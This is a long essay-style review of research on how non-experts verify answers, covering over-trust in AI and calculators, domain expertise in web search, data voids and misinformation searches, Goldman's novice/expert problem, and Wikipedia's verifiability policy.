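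Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Current models would probably raise the scores of novices who defer to them, but it is much less clear that they would make anyone better at overriding them. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't hide from participants whether they had AI, and knowing this may have made people try harder or give up sooner. Nor could they rule out that some web-only participants used AI elsewhere, which would have raised the web-only scores.

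### Confidence with and without AI

When novices said they were 100% sure, they were right about 35% of the time with only the web and about 45% of the time with AI. Those answers would have very poor Brier scores of about 0.65 and 0.55.

The improvement may not mean fewer confident mistakes, because people with AI reported very high confidence much more often. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the web-only group is fully sure of 20 and the AI group is fully sure of 50. The web-only group would get 13 of these answers wrong, and the AI group 27 or 28. Someone who acts only on answers that a novice is sure about would therefore get more right answers from the AI group, but also more wrong ones.

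Training in a field doesn't by itself make confidence a good guide to accuracy. Among the medical residents whom Staal and colleagues timed, each resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy.

### Calculators

A calculator does one step of a problem and leaves the rest to the user. In GPQA's question about two quantum states, it would do only the division. Research on nursing students who calculate drug doses weakly supports this. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* reviews three studies. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual errors. Of the other two, one found a marginal benefit and the other found no significant difference.

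Users also seldom question what a calculator shows them. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) had students solve six problems with an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to the answer on two of them. In one of these, students had to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and those who typed the subtraction correctly saw 60 instead of 52. Although there was no time limit, only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator on that problem retyped the calculation or overrode the result. On a harder division problem, only 8 of 109 did.

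Nearly all of these students could presumably have subtracted 1942 from 1994 by hand. They missed the error because nothing prompted them to look for it, whereas a novice checking a biology answer may look hard and not see it. Knowledge still helped, since students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to notice the error.

In a later experiment, LaCour and colleagues offered students a reward for good performance. The students' overall accuracy went up, but they were no more likely to become suspicious of the calculator. The ten novices who took Zhang and colleagues' multi-select tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. A bonus might have raised their scores, but the calculator result gives little reason to think it would have made them better at catching a model's mistakes.

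## How knowledge of a field changes the way people search

Zhang and colleagues suspected that novices fail mainly because they can't find the right source. If so, lessons in searching might help them do nearly as well as experts, and one course would work for every subject. But experts may find the right source because of what they already know about the subject, which takes years to learn.

*Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, a survey of specialist search by Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), treats knowledge of a field and skill at searching as separate dimensions. One of its examples is a doctor who searches the web for the legal rules on flying a camera drone. She is a non-expert in drone law, however well she searches. A librarian looking up a heart drug may search better than a cardiologist but understand less of the results.

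### What experts do differently

Much of the evidence comes from logs of people's ordinary web searches. In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) compared experts with non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. Their data covered 90 million search sessions, according to Tamine and Chouquet (2016) in *On the impact of domain expertise on query formulation, relevance assessment*. The two groups differed in the length and vocabulary of their queries and in the sites they visited. In *Lessons from the Journey*, Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues report that experts also saw a wider range of sites, returned more often to an earlier page to try a different link, and spent less time on each page. Experts may spend less time because they read technical text faster and find the part they need sooner.

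Search logs don't record who is an expert, so Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues (2015) had to guess. In *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain*, they treated searches that led to PubMed as the work of medical experts, though by one estimate a third of PubMed's users are laypeople. They also counted a session as successful if it ended with a click on a link, a measure by which the chemistry rater's search would have succeeded.

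The experts had a higher success rate only in their own field. Finance experts did no better than non-experts on medical searches, and perhaps did worse. If the experts' advantage came from general intelligence or practice with search engines, they should have had it in other fields too.

Smaller experiments give a better idea of how knowledge helps. In a 2001 experiment described by Tamine and Chouquet, Bhavnani gave health and shopping tasks to five experts in health searches and four in online shopping. In their own area, the experts started from sites they already knew. To find a camera, the shopping experts went from reviews to price comparisons to discounts. Outside their area, the experts started from a general search engine and often ended up on irrelevant pages.

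Wildemuth followed 77 students through a microbiology course and had them search for answers to the same kind of clinical problem before the course, at the end of it and six months later. As they learned more, they chose better search terms. Because the students were the same each time, differences in ability between them can't explain the improvement, though practice at the task might explain some of it.

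Knowledge also helps people decide when to stop searching and when to keep going. Palotti and colleagues cite an experiment by Duggan and Payne, with questions about music and football, in which people who knew the topic abandoned unproductive searches sooner. A chemist who knows that methyl groups can shift would see that the page on Markovnikov's rule answers only part of the question, and might keep searching.

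### One condition, two queries

A patient and a doctor who search PubMed for the same condition can get different results. *Analysis of PubMed User Sessions Using a Full-Day PubMed Query Log* (Yoo and Mosa, 2015) gives the example of the queries "high blood pressure" and "hypertension [MeSH]". MeSH is the set of subject headings that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign to articles after reading them in full. The second query returns only articles that an indexer has labelled with the hypertension heading.

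PubMed recognises "high blood pressure" as a synonym and adds the heading to the patient's search, but it also keeps her own words, so she gets every article that has the heading or matches her phrase. Suppose 1,000 articles have the heading and 600 match the phrase, including 200 that also have the heading. The doctor gets 1,000 articles, while the patient gets 1,400, including 400 that mention high blood pressure but are mostly about something else. She gets everything the doctor finds, but she has to recognise the other 400 as irrelevant, and in 2015 PubMed did not sort its results by relevance.

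Most of the doctor's advantage here comes from using the tag in square brackets, which is a search skill. If she typed "hypertension" without the tag, PubMed would expand her query in the same way. A list of synonyms would not have helped the chemistry rater either, because "HBr alkene addition" is not a lay term for "carbocation rearrangement".

Experts and novices may need different pages for the same query. *Domain Expertise Determination*, a patent application by White, Dumais and Teevan (2016), gives the example of a chef and an astrophysicist who both search for "Mars", the chef for basic facts about the planet and the astrophysicist for scientific papers. It proposes that search engines estimate a user's expertise and rank overview pages higher for novices. This would make the results easier to read, but the answer to an expert-level question may depend on a detail found only on a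 specialist page. The application also allows for a separate section of expert results, which a non-expert judging such a question would probably need.

### Medical students against computer scientists

Most comparisons can't separate knowledge from search skill, because people who know a field have usually also had more practice searching it. To address this, Chevalier and Dosso (2025), in *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills on Medical Information*, compared ten medical students and residents with ten computer science students. The computer science students rated their own search ability higher (4.4 against 3.1), but they averaged 0.5 on a ten-question medical quiz, while the medical group averaged 5.

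All 20 participants did three tasks at home, without a time limit. They had to learn about endometriosis, decide whether an 83-year-old woman should start an anticoagulant, and diagnose a 47-year-old man with pain under his left ribs. They could not take notes, and they wrote each answer after closing the browser. In the table, the medical group's figure comes first in each pair.

| Task | Average score | Minutes spent | Medical keywords added to those in the task |
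|---|---|---|---|
| Endometriosis (out of 4) | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.1 / 8.7 | 1.8 / 0.3 |
| Anticoagulant (out of 1) | 0.85 / 0.1 | 10.6 / 15.6 | 4.8 / 2.7 |
| Diagnosis (out of 1) | 0.9 / 0 | 11.8 / 18.3 | 4.0 / 2.0 |

The paper has some small inconsistencies. Its text gives 1.6 instead of 1.8 for the first keyword figure, and ten people who each score 0 or 1 can't average 0.85. But nine correct diagnoses against none is very unlikely to be luck, even with ten people in each group. The sample is too small to show much else. The computer scientists' true success rate on such a case could be as high as about 30%, and individual times varied too much to tell whether they were really slower.

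Vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the diagnosis result. The task description already contained the technical terms, such as "polycythemia" (too many red blood cells) and "splenic hypodensities" (dark patches on a scan of the spleen), so anyone could search for them. The computer scientists didn't know how these findings were connected, which would have led them to the answer, a splenic infarction. Polycythemia makes blood clot more easily, a clot can cut off the blood supply to part of the spleen, and the damaged tissue looks dark on the scan.

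The only statistically significant difference in keywords was on endometriosis, where the medical group's extra words mostly related to websites they already knew, such as those of a government health agency and a gynaecologists' association. Their apparently better vocabulary was therefore partly knowledge of which websites to use.

The patient in the anticoagulant task had had a stroke and had an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, which favoured giving her the drug. But she had also fallen three times in two months, and anticoagulants make bleeding after a fall more dangerous. According to the answer key, she should be treated, because that was not too many falls for her age. Only one of the ten computer scientists got this right, although both groups used the same Swiss medical journal and the credibility scores for the pages they visited did not differ significantly. Finding a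 good source was apparently not enough for this kind of question, because an article can describe both risks without explaining how to weigh them for this patient.

Across the three tasks, the medical group used hospital websites more, while the computer scientists relied more on consumer health sites and unverified pages. Hardly anyone in either group used research databases such as PubMed. The computer scientists nearly matched the medical group on the endometriosis task, which only required collecting information. However, they mostly reported what endometriosis is, how common it is and its symptoms, and seldom mentioned treatment.

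Nobody answered the questions before searching. Some of the medical students may have recognised the splenic infarction from the description and used the web only to confirm it. Writing from memory also favours people who already know the subject. The gap therefore includes both what the medical group already knew and any advantage it had in searching. The study also did not test search skill directly, and people who rate themselves as good searchers may just be confident.

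The computer scientists weren't always aware that they had failed. At most one of them was right on either of the two patient cases, yet on average they rated their answers 2.9 out of 4 on one case, where 3 means "good", and 1.8 on the other. Chevalier and Dosso's text and table differ on which case got which rating.

### Could search training replace knowledge of the field?

There is a reasonable case for search training. In the research that Yoo and Mosa review, medical librarians use more of PubMed's functions than ordinary users do and get better results. Some studies found that subject knowledge helped only people who also knew how to use the search system. Others, including several that used the medical database MEDLINE, found that subject knowledge made no significant difference to how many of the relevant documents people found or how many irrelevant ones they collected.

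These studies counted relevant documents, whereas Chevalier and Dosso scored answers. Both sets of results could be right if search skill helps people find documents and knowledge of the field helps them turn those documents into an answer. A librarian, for example, might find the best article on anticoagulants and falls and still not know whether this woman should take the drug.

Yoo and Mosa analysed nearly three million PubMed queries from a single day and found that people who used tags or subject headings tended to finish after fewer queries. Yoo and Mosa assumed that a short session was a successful one, but people also stop when they give up or find a wrong answer they like, so the study doesn't settle whether tags and subject headings make searches more successful.

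Experts often search in unsophisticated ways. Yoo and Mosa cite research in which scientists used PubMed much as novices do, by typing a few keywords and scanning the titles. In an experiment that Chevalier and Dosso describe, emergency medicine residents gave more wrong answers to clinical questions and answered "unsure" less often when they used Google. Doctors might therefore benefit from search training too, though the medical students in Toulouse did well on their two cases while hardly using research databases.

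Some good search habits look teachable. Feufel and Stahl (*What do Web-Use Skill Differences Imply for Online Health Information Searches?*, 2012) observed 22 German-speaking adults looking for health information. All ten skilled web users typed two or more search terms, while ten of the twelve less skilled users typed only one. Nine of the skilled users chose links by who had published the page, while seven of the less skilled users went by keywords that often had little to do with their original search. The skilled users were also about two minutes faster per search. These differences may partly reflect age and education rather than skill, because the skilled users were all under 30 and the others were all at least 50.

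When a task called for advice, such as whether a friend's child should have a vaccination, the users who were skilled at searching reached a conclusion in 6 of 28 searches. The less skilled users reached one in 22 of 30, each time based on an opinion they already held. Declining to give medical advice after five minutes on Google may well be wise, but a paid rater usually has to give a verdict. The study looked at how people searched, not at whether they were right.

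In *A Multimodal Analysis of Online Information Foraging in Health-Related Topics*, Zörgő, Peters and colleagues (2025) compared ten people who had studied or worked in librarianship, journalism or a related profession with ten from other backgrounds. Each participant spent ten minutes researching theories about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19, then explained what had made each page seem trustworthy or not. The researchers compared the signs of credibility on each page with those the participant had noticed, and scored the match from 0 to 1. The study was mainly a trial of this method, which could show whether trained searchers overlook fewer signs of credibility. It could not show whether they are right more often, because the origin of the virus is disputed and there was no answer key.

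GPQA gives more direct evidence against relying on search training, because its non-experts were presumably used to finding and reading papers and still scored only 34%. A short course is unlikely to make a hired rater better at research than those non-experts. It might still help when the obstacle is a poor query or an unreliable site. Researchers could test this by teaching a random half of a group of non-experts to search and the other half the basics of the field, for the same number of hours, and then giving everyone the same expert-level questions.

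Teaching non-experts the field may be more feasible than it sounds. Palotti and colleagues point out that patients sometimes come to know more about their own disease than medical professionals do. Similarly, the chemistry rater needed to learn about only one kind of rearrangement, not all of organic chemistry, though she would have needed someone who knew the field to tell her that.

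## How the wording of a query shapes what a checker finds

A checker who doesn't know a field's vocabulary can take some technical terms from the answer she is checking. The easiest query is therefore the claim itself, or a phrase copied from it. But search engines rank pages higher if they share words with the query, and pages that share a claim's words often repeat the claim.

A checker's search can go wrong for three separate reasons. She may already believe the claim and word her query to suit it, which is a form of confirmation bias. An open mind protects her against this problem but not the other two. The engine may match her words too closely, or so few good pages may use those words that even an excellent engine finds little. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) calls this last case a data void, a search term for which the relevant material is limited, missing or "deeply problematic".

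### One article, two queries

In 2021 a false news article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, had people check the article with Google and recorded their queries and the results.

The query "US engineered famine this winter" differs from "US famine this winter" by one word, which adds the accusation that somebody is causing the famine on purpose. A reliable outlet covering food prices has no reason to write "engineered famine", but sites that copy the story from each other all use it, so a search engine that matches the phrase will find the copies. In the experiment, 63% of queries that included "engineered famine" returned at least one site rated unreliable, while no query that included "famine"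 without "engineered" in front of it did.

Some people who typed "engineered" may have copied the phrase from the article in order to debunk it. Word matching alone was not enough to mislead searchers, because the same query would have brought up rebuttals if reliable outlets had published any that quoted the phrase.

Some data voids are deliberate. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls groups that built up content around terms nobody else used, so that anyone who searched for those terms would find many pages in agreement. Others arise without manipulation. When Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, the company's head of search blamed data voids, according to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*. Some of the odd advice came from joke comments about ten years old, which had little competition because few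 people ask such questions.

### Five experiments with false news

Guides to spotting misinformation often tell readers to look a story up. Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021. They selected popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets, and six professional fact-checkers rated each one as "true", "false or misleading", or "impossible to determine". The most common rating for each article was treated as the correct answer.

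In the first experiment, about 3,000 US adults judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of them to search online first. Searching raised the share of false articles that people rated true from about 30% to about 36%, an increase of 5.7 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The other experiments produced similar or larger increases.

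| Experiment | False articles: change in share rated true (points) | True articles: change in share rated true (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Two groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

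In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false". The physicians in McKibbon and colleagues' study changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate, but they corrected about 41% of their wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the news readers could also answer "could not determine". Still, their main problem seems to have been that searching corrected so few of their mistakes.

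The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, three to six months after the articles came out. The effect was almost the same size, even though there had been time for fact-checks and better reporting to appear.

The weakest part of this work is the fact-checkers' ratings, which were used as the answer key. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose rating would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, searching still increased belief in false articles, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments, perhaps only because fewer articles remained. No single experiment is very convincing, but five results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

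### What people saw when they searched

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded their queries, the top ten Google results and the pages they visited. The researchers used scores from NewsGuard, a rating service, to judge how reliable news sites were. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

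The increase in false belief occurred mainly among people who saw such links. Those who saw only highly rated news sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. But the researchers couldn't assign search results at random. People with lower digital literacy tended to get worse results, and they may also have been easier to persuade.

On average, people who saw only reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Kylan Rutherford, who worked on a follow-up from the same lab, describes the finding as showing that Google is helpful when it has reliable links to draw on, which is a stronger claim than the published result supports.

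About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned an unreliable link, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the difference arises because searching for a headline tends to bring up the article itself, but when the researchers excluded the original article, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

Most queries that returned a bad link were ones people worded themselves, perhaps because these often kept a phrase such as "engineered famine". Pasted headlines account for only about a quarter of the queries with bad links, if they make up 9% of all queries and return a bad link 77% of the time, compared with 21% for the other 91%. If everyone who pasted a headline had instead written a query with that 21% risk, the share of queries with a bad link would have fallen from about 26% to 21%.

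Political belief seems to have mattered less. People whose politics matched the article's were slightly more likely to see unreliable sites, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### True articles

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, as the table shows. The effect was larger for true articles from low-quality outlets (10.5 points in the first experiment) than for those from mainstream ones (4.5 points). This makes sense, since a reader who doesn't trust an unfamiliar site can reasonably be reassured by similar coverage elsewhere. Belief in the mainstream articles also had less room to rise, because 65–80% of people who hadn't searched already believed them.

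Whether searching helps overall therefore depends on how many of the articles are false. In the first experiment, searching added 7.2 correct acceptances per 100 true articles and 5.7 mistaken ones per 100 false articles, so the gains outweigh the losses if fewer than about 56% of the articles are false. With the second experiment's figures, the limit is about 23%.

However, a person who became more willing to say "true" would produce the same pattern without getting better at telling true from false.

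### When searching for a false claim works

Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, found the opposite in Japan. They asked people to judge the claim that more than 20% of welfare recipients are Korean residents of Japan (the true figure was about 1.7%). Some participants first spent five to ten minutes searching for information about this claim, while a control group looked up an unrelated one. Belief in the welfare claim was 25.6% among those who had looked it up and 37.9% in the control group.

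People who disliked South Korea benefited most from searching, although the researchers had expected confirmation bias to make things worse for them. Among these people, belief was about 50% in the control group and 26% in the search group. About half of the original participants dropped out, although the two groups remained similar. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* also found that 104 people who had watched misleading videos rated them as less credible after searching, though their initial ratings were already fairly low.

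The findings probably conflict because typing a claim into a search engine works when the people who refute it use the same words as the people who spread it. Critics of a well-known false statistic quote it and can cite an official figure against it, but few reliable outlets rebut a new article about an "engineered famine". The studies also differed in country, search engine and how long people had to search, so this explanation needs a direct test.

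### How much is the searcher's own belief to blame?

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tried to separate the searcher's belief from the engine's response. They first asked people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then what they would type to learn more. People's queries leaned slightly towards what they already believed, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Depending on the topic, only 9% to 34% of queries leaned either way.

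The correlation was higher (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm their belief, so people can evidently write a leading query while honestly trying to find the answer.

Leung and Urminsky then removed the influence of belief by assigning queries at random. On a seven-point scale, people rated caffeine's effect on health at 5.06 on average after searching for "caffeine health benefits", 3.51 after searching for its risks, and 4.43 after searching for both. To check that the wording of the assignment hadn't influenced people directly, the researchers told another group that they were seeing results for one of the three queries, but showed everyone the same page. This group's beliefs did not differ by query, so the results themselves had changed people's minds in the first group. The results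 also affected behaviour. Students who had searched for benefits chose a caffeinated drink over a decaffeinated one 52% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had searched for risks.

Search engines respond strongly to leading queries, but people write fewer of them than confirmation bias might suggest. In another experiment, people searched either with their own words or with a query that covered both benefits and risks. Each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 extra points afterwards when people used their own words, and 0.55 when they used the balanced query. Most of the persistence of belief in this experiment therefore did not depend on how people worded their queries.

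Belief also affects how people use the results. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compared people with a negative prior belief about a health topic with a neutral group. Those with little skill in using online health information spent less time on the results, clicked links nearer the top and opened fewer pages that contradicted them. More skilled people did the opposite. A positive prior belief did not affect how long people looked or how far down they clicked, and hardly anyone's belief changed.

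White's research on health searches suggests that even neutral wording may not produce balanced results. His *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013) drew on a survey of people's past searches and on human ratings of captions and results. In this and later work, he found that search engines favour pages that answer "yes" to a medical question, or that say a treatment helps, even when the evidence is inconclusive or negative. A search for "Does melatonin work for jet lag?" seems neutral, but it may still return pages that lean towards one answer.

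White's *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* reports that searching changed people's beliefs about yes/no medical questions only slightly, and patients who look up their symptoms also tend to keep their first diagnosis.

### From news to technical answers

Some publishers copy and promote false news, but a chatbot's wrong technical answer may appear nowhere else. The chemistry rater went wrong after reading a correct account of Markovnikov's rule, so NewsGuard-style ratings of sites wouldn't have helped her. In Aslett and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw only reliable sites were not harmed.

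Searching for the full wrong answer might serve her better than searching for the rule. A page that explains the methyl shift may well name 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane as the product that students wrongly expect. The correction would then share words with the mistake, as with the Japanese welfare claim. This wouldn't help with an unusual mistake that no teacher has written about.

Technical topics also have data voids that form because specialists never write down what everyone in their field knows, or describe it in words that outsiders don't use. Nobody has filled these gaps with falsehoods, so the usual search result is probably a page that is true but doesn't answer the question.

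Confirmation bias may work differently too. A non-expert often has no prior opinion about a reaction product, but she may adopt the chatbot's answer before she starts searching. Raters who check AI answers can grow more confident in wrong ones. Health claims are more like news claims, because many sites have reasons to repeat that a treatment works. Even so, consumers who searched for answers to health questions in an earlier study had a net gain of about 21 percentage points, so Aslett and colleagues' result shouldn't be read as a general rule about searching.

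### Searching for the opposite, or for the topic

A second search doesn't help much if the searcher chooses the query the same way as before. In a small study of 130 people, Leung and Urminsky asked half of them to search again about caffeine. The final beliefs of people who searched twice followed their original beliefs at least as closely as those of people who searched once.

Thinking about the opposite query worked better. Before searching, some people considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. Running both searches might reduce the gap further, but these experiments didn't test that.

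For technical answers, the opposite claim is often unclear. Adding "not" to the chatbot's answer leaves the wording of the query nearly unchanged. A more useful query would name a specific alternative, such as 2-bromo-2,3-dimethylbutane, but the rater would have to know that alternative already. A multiple-choice question makes this easier because the rater can search for each option and compare the results.

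She can also search for the topic and leave out the chatbot's answer and any reason it gave. Her query would then be something like "HBr 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene major product", without "Markovnikov". This is a sensible first search and takes little effort. But it omits terms that may be useful if the chatbot is right, and it still doesn't mention a rearrangement, which is the idea she is missing.

### Changing the search engine

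Leung and Urminsky also built a search engine that could quietly replace or supplement the results for a person's query. When it mixed in results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", people viewed caffeine more favourably than those who saw only the results for their own query. The people who saw the mixed results found them just as useful and relevant. A chatbot told to give several perspectives had a similar effect on beliefs about age and mental ability, compared with one told to give the most relevant answer.

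These experiments measured whether beliefs changed, but had no answer key to show whether they became more accurate. Wanting people to see both sides is reasonable for a topic like the health effects of caffeine, but when a question has one right answer, adding other viewpoints could bring in wrong ones. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that on topics with a lot of misinformation, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, broader results would help some searchers and expose others to falsehoods they wouldn't have seen.

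A search engine could instead warn people that its results are poor. Google did this for a time, with separate banners for results it considered low-quality, irrelevant or rapidly changing. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million queries people had shared on social media. They found that the low-quality warnings were inconsistent and covered only a small fraction of the data voids they identified. According to Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids*, Google stopped showing those warnings in the weeks before the 2024 US election, with no obvious improvement in the results.

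## How non-experts judge sources, and Wikipedia's verifiability policy

Without such warnings, a searcher has to decide which results to believe. If she can't tell whether a claim is true, she may still be able to tell whether the person making it is likely to know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how well a novice can do this when two experts contradict each other. A chemist can judge another chemist by comparing his statements with what she knows. Goldman's novice has no opinions about the field, or doesn't trust them enough to use them, so she needs other kinds of evidence. Goldman considers five: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

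### Two experts who disagree

A non-expert often can't judge an argument's premises or whether they support its conclusion, but she can see how each side responds to objections. Suppose one chemist defends the Markovnikov product, a second objects that a methyl group will move, and the first never answers. Even if she doesn't know why a methyl group would move, she can see that the objection went unanswered. Goldman thinks she may reasonably take this as a sign that the second chemist knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Chatbots can also answer almost any objection within seconds, so a rater learns very little from seeing that one had a reply.

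Agreement among experts looks more solid. Suppose experts are right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and the novice starts with even odds on a claim. One expert's support raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But experts read and teach each other. When expert Y agrees with expert X about a claim H, the correct multiplier is

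P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The odds also stay at 4 to 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as he does so equally often when H is true and when it is false. By this reasoning, a leader and ten followers count as one expert. If two other experts independently reached the opposite view, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of their view.

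A novice seldom knows which experts have adopted their opinions from others. Goldman thinks a novice can often expect scientists to check each other's work, which makes their opinions at least partly independent, so near-unanimity among them may well justify trust. A closer split is much weaker evidence.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle about followers is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One plausible exception is a follower who chose his leader carefully, for example after seeing whose predictions came true and whose failed. His choice is new evidence for the novice that the leader is reliable, but it helps her only if she knows something about how he chose.

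Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that those experts consider basic. Credentials are therefore worth little if the field is unsound. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of mental health professionals, whose expertise Dawes doubted despite their many credentials. Even in a sound field, a credential covers the field as a whole and not the question at hand, and GPQA's experts often missed questions in their own fields.

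Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored reports on their more promising drugs, which would explain some of the difference, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who paid. Evidence about interests doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias, such as exaggerating its results to attract funding.

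Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer's past predictions have repeatedly come true, a novice can trust the next one without understanding the calculation. The same applies to a mechanic whose repaired cars run. Doctors are harder to judge this way, since many patients would have recovered anyway. A juror can't collect the track records of the experts who testify.

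A rater could also judge an AI system by its track record. GPT-6 Astra's score on GPQA Diamond is a good reason to trust its answers to similar questions, but it doesn't help her identify which of those answers are wrong.

Goldman's conclusion is "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It agrees that trying to settle the issue oneself is unlikely to work well as a way to choose between experts, but it proposes giving up the problem instead of looking for better ways to rate them. That may be good advice for someone who can stay undecided, but patients and paid raters usually can't.

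### Lateral reading

Most of this evidence is outside the page that makes the claim. Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about its author or publisher, instead of studying the page for signs of quality. Suppose a searcher finds an article defending a sweetener, published by an institute she has never heard of. The institute controls the article's layout, its references and how it describes the institute's staff. She opens a new tab, searches for the institute's name and finds a newspaper report that sweetener manufacturers fund it, which the institute's article doesn't mention.

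Her query also avoids the claim's wording, and searching for a publisher's name may bring up its critics as well as its supporters. Most of the skilled web users in Feufel and Stahl's study already paid attention to who had published a page.

Lateral reading should work best against publishers who mislead people. It wouldn't have helped the chemistry rater, whose source was sound, and it probably wouldn't have helped the computer science students who misjudged the anticoagulant case. An obscure author may have no reputation to look up. If a reader finds five pages praising a well-known author, all the praise may come from one source.

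### Verifiability

English Wikipedia's rules are based on the same idea. Its editors don't have to identify themselves, so an editor can't settle an argument by claiming to be a chemist and has to cite a source instead.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, requires that readers be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor who adds a statement must show that it meets this requirement. Editors must cite a source for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must "directly support" the statement, meaning that it contains the information explicitly.

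Wikipedia's tests for a reliable source closely resemble Goldman's kinds of evidence. Editors look for a reputation for accuracy, which is a kind of track record, and check for conflicts of interest. In fields such as science and medicine, they prefer peer-reviewed work, which other experts have had a chance to challenge. An exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources, especially if it contradicts the prevailing view in its field. When reliable sources disagree, editors present each view in rough proportion to its prominence. This last rule depends on how many sources support a view, so it has the problem Goldman identified, that agreement adds little evidence when some people are just following others.

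Editors can remove a statement that has no source, or add the tag "citation needed" and wait for someone to supply one. Another tag, "failed verification", marks a statement whose cited source doesn't contain the information. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales complained in 2006 that editors tagged unsourced claims too often. He wanted them to remove such claims aggressively, especially negative ones about living people.

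The standard is stricter for medicine. Under the policy, a newspaper is not a reliable source for medical claims, and a medical researcher is a better source than a journalist. This makes sense because a newspaper may accurately report one trial that later trials contradict. Editors have also put Healthline, a popular health website, on Wikipedia's spam blacklist for publishing misinformation.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy doesn't require editors to establish that a statement is true. The policy used to define its threshold as "verifiability, not truth", and the principle still applies. Even an editor who is certain of a fact can't add it until a reliable source has published it. In practice, many editors also care about truth. *Verifiability, and truth*, a Wikipedia essay that offers editors' advice but isn't official policy, recommends that content also conform to known facts.

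### A dispute that sources can settle

A companion policy bans original research, including conclusions that editors draw by combining sources. Suppose a Wikipedia article states that hydrogen bromide reacts with 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene to give mainly 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane, and cites a textbook page on Markovnikov's rule. A second editor changes the product to 2-bromo-2,3-dimethylbutane and cites a different textbook. A third editor, who knows no chemistry, checks both books. The first covers the rule but not 3,3-dimethyl-1-butene, so the original writer must have applied the rule himself. The compound and its product both appear in the second book, so she keeps the second version.

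She gets the right answer without knowing what a methyl shift is. The chemistry rater failed when she had to apply a general rule to a particular compound. Wikipedia's ban on original research prohibits editors from taking that step.

The method works only if somebody has published the answer. If neither book had named the compound, the third editor could have deleted the sentence with little loss to the encyclopedia.

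### An error that the sources share

Suppose a review article from 1985 misprints a compound's melting point as 96 °C instead of 69 °C. Five textbooks copy the number from the review, and the Wikipedia article cites all five. A chemist who has melted the compound in her own laboratory changes the figure to 69 °C. Another editor correctly follows the verifiability policy and changes it back, because five reliable sources outweigh an unpublished measurement.

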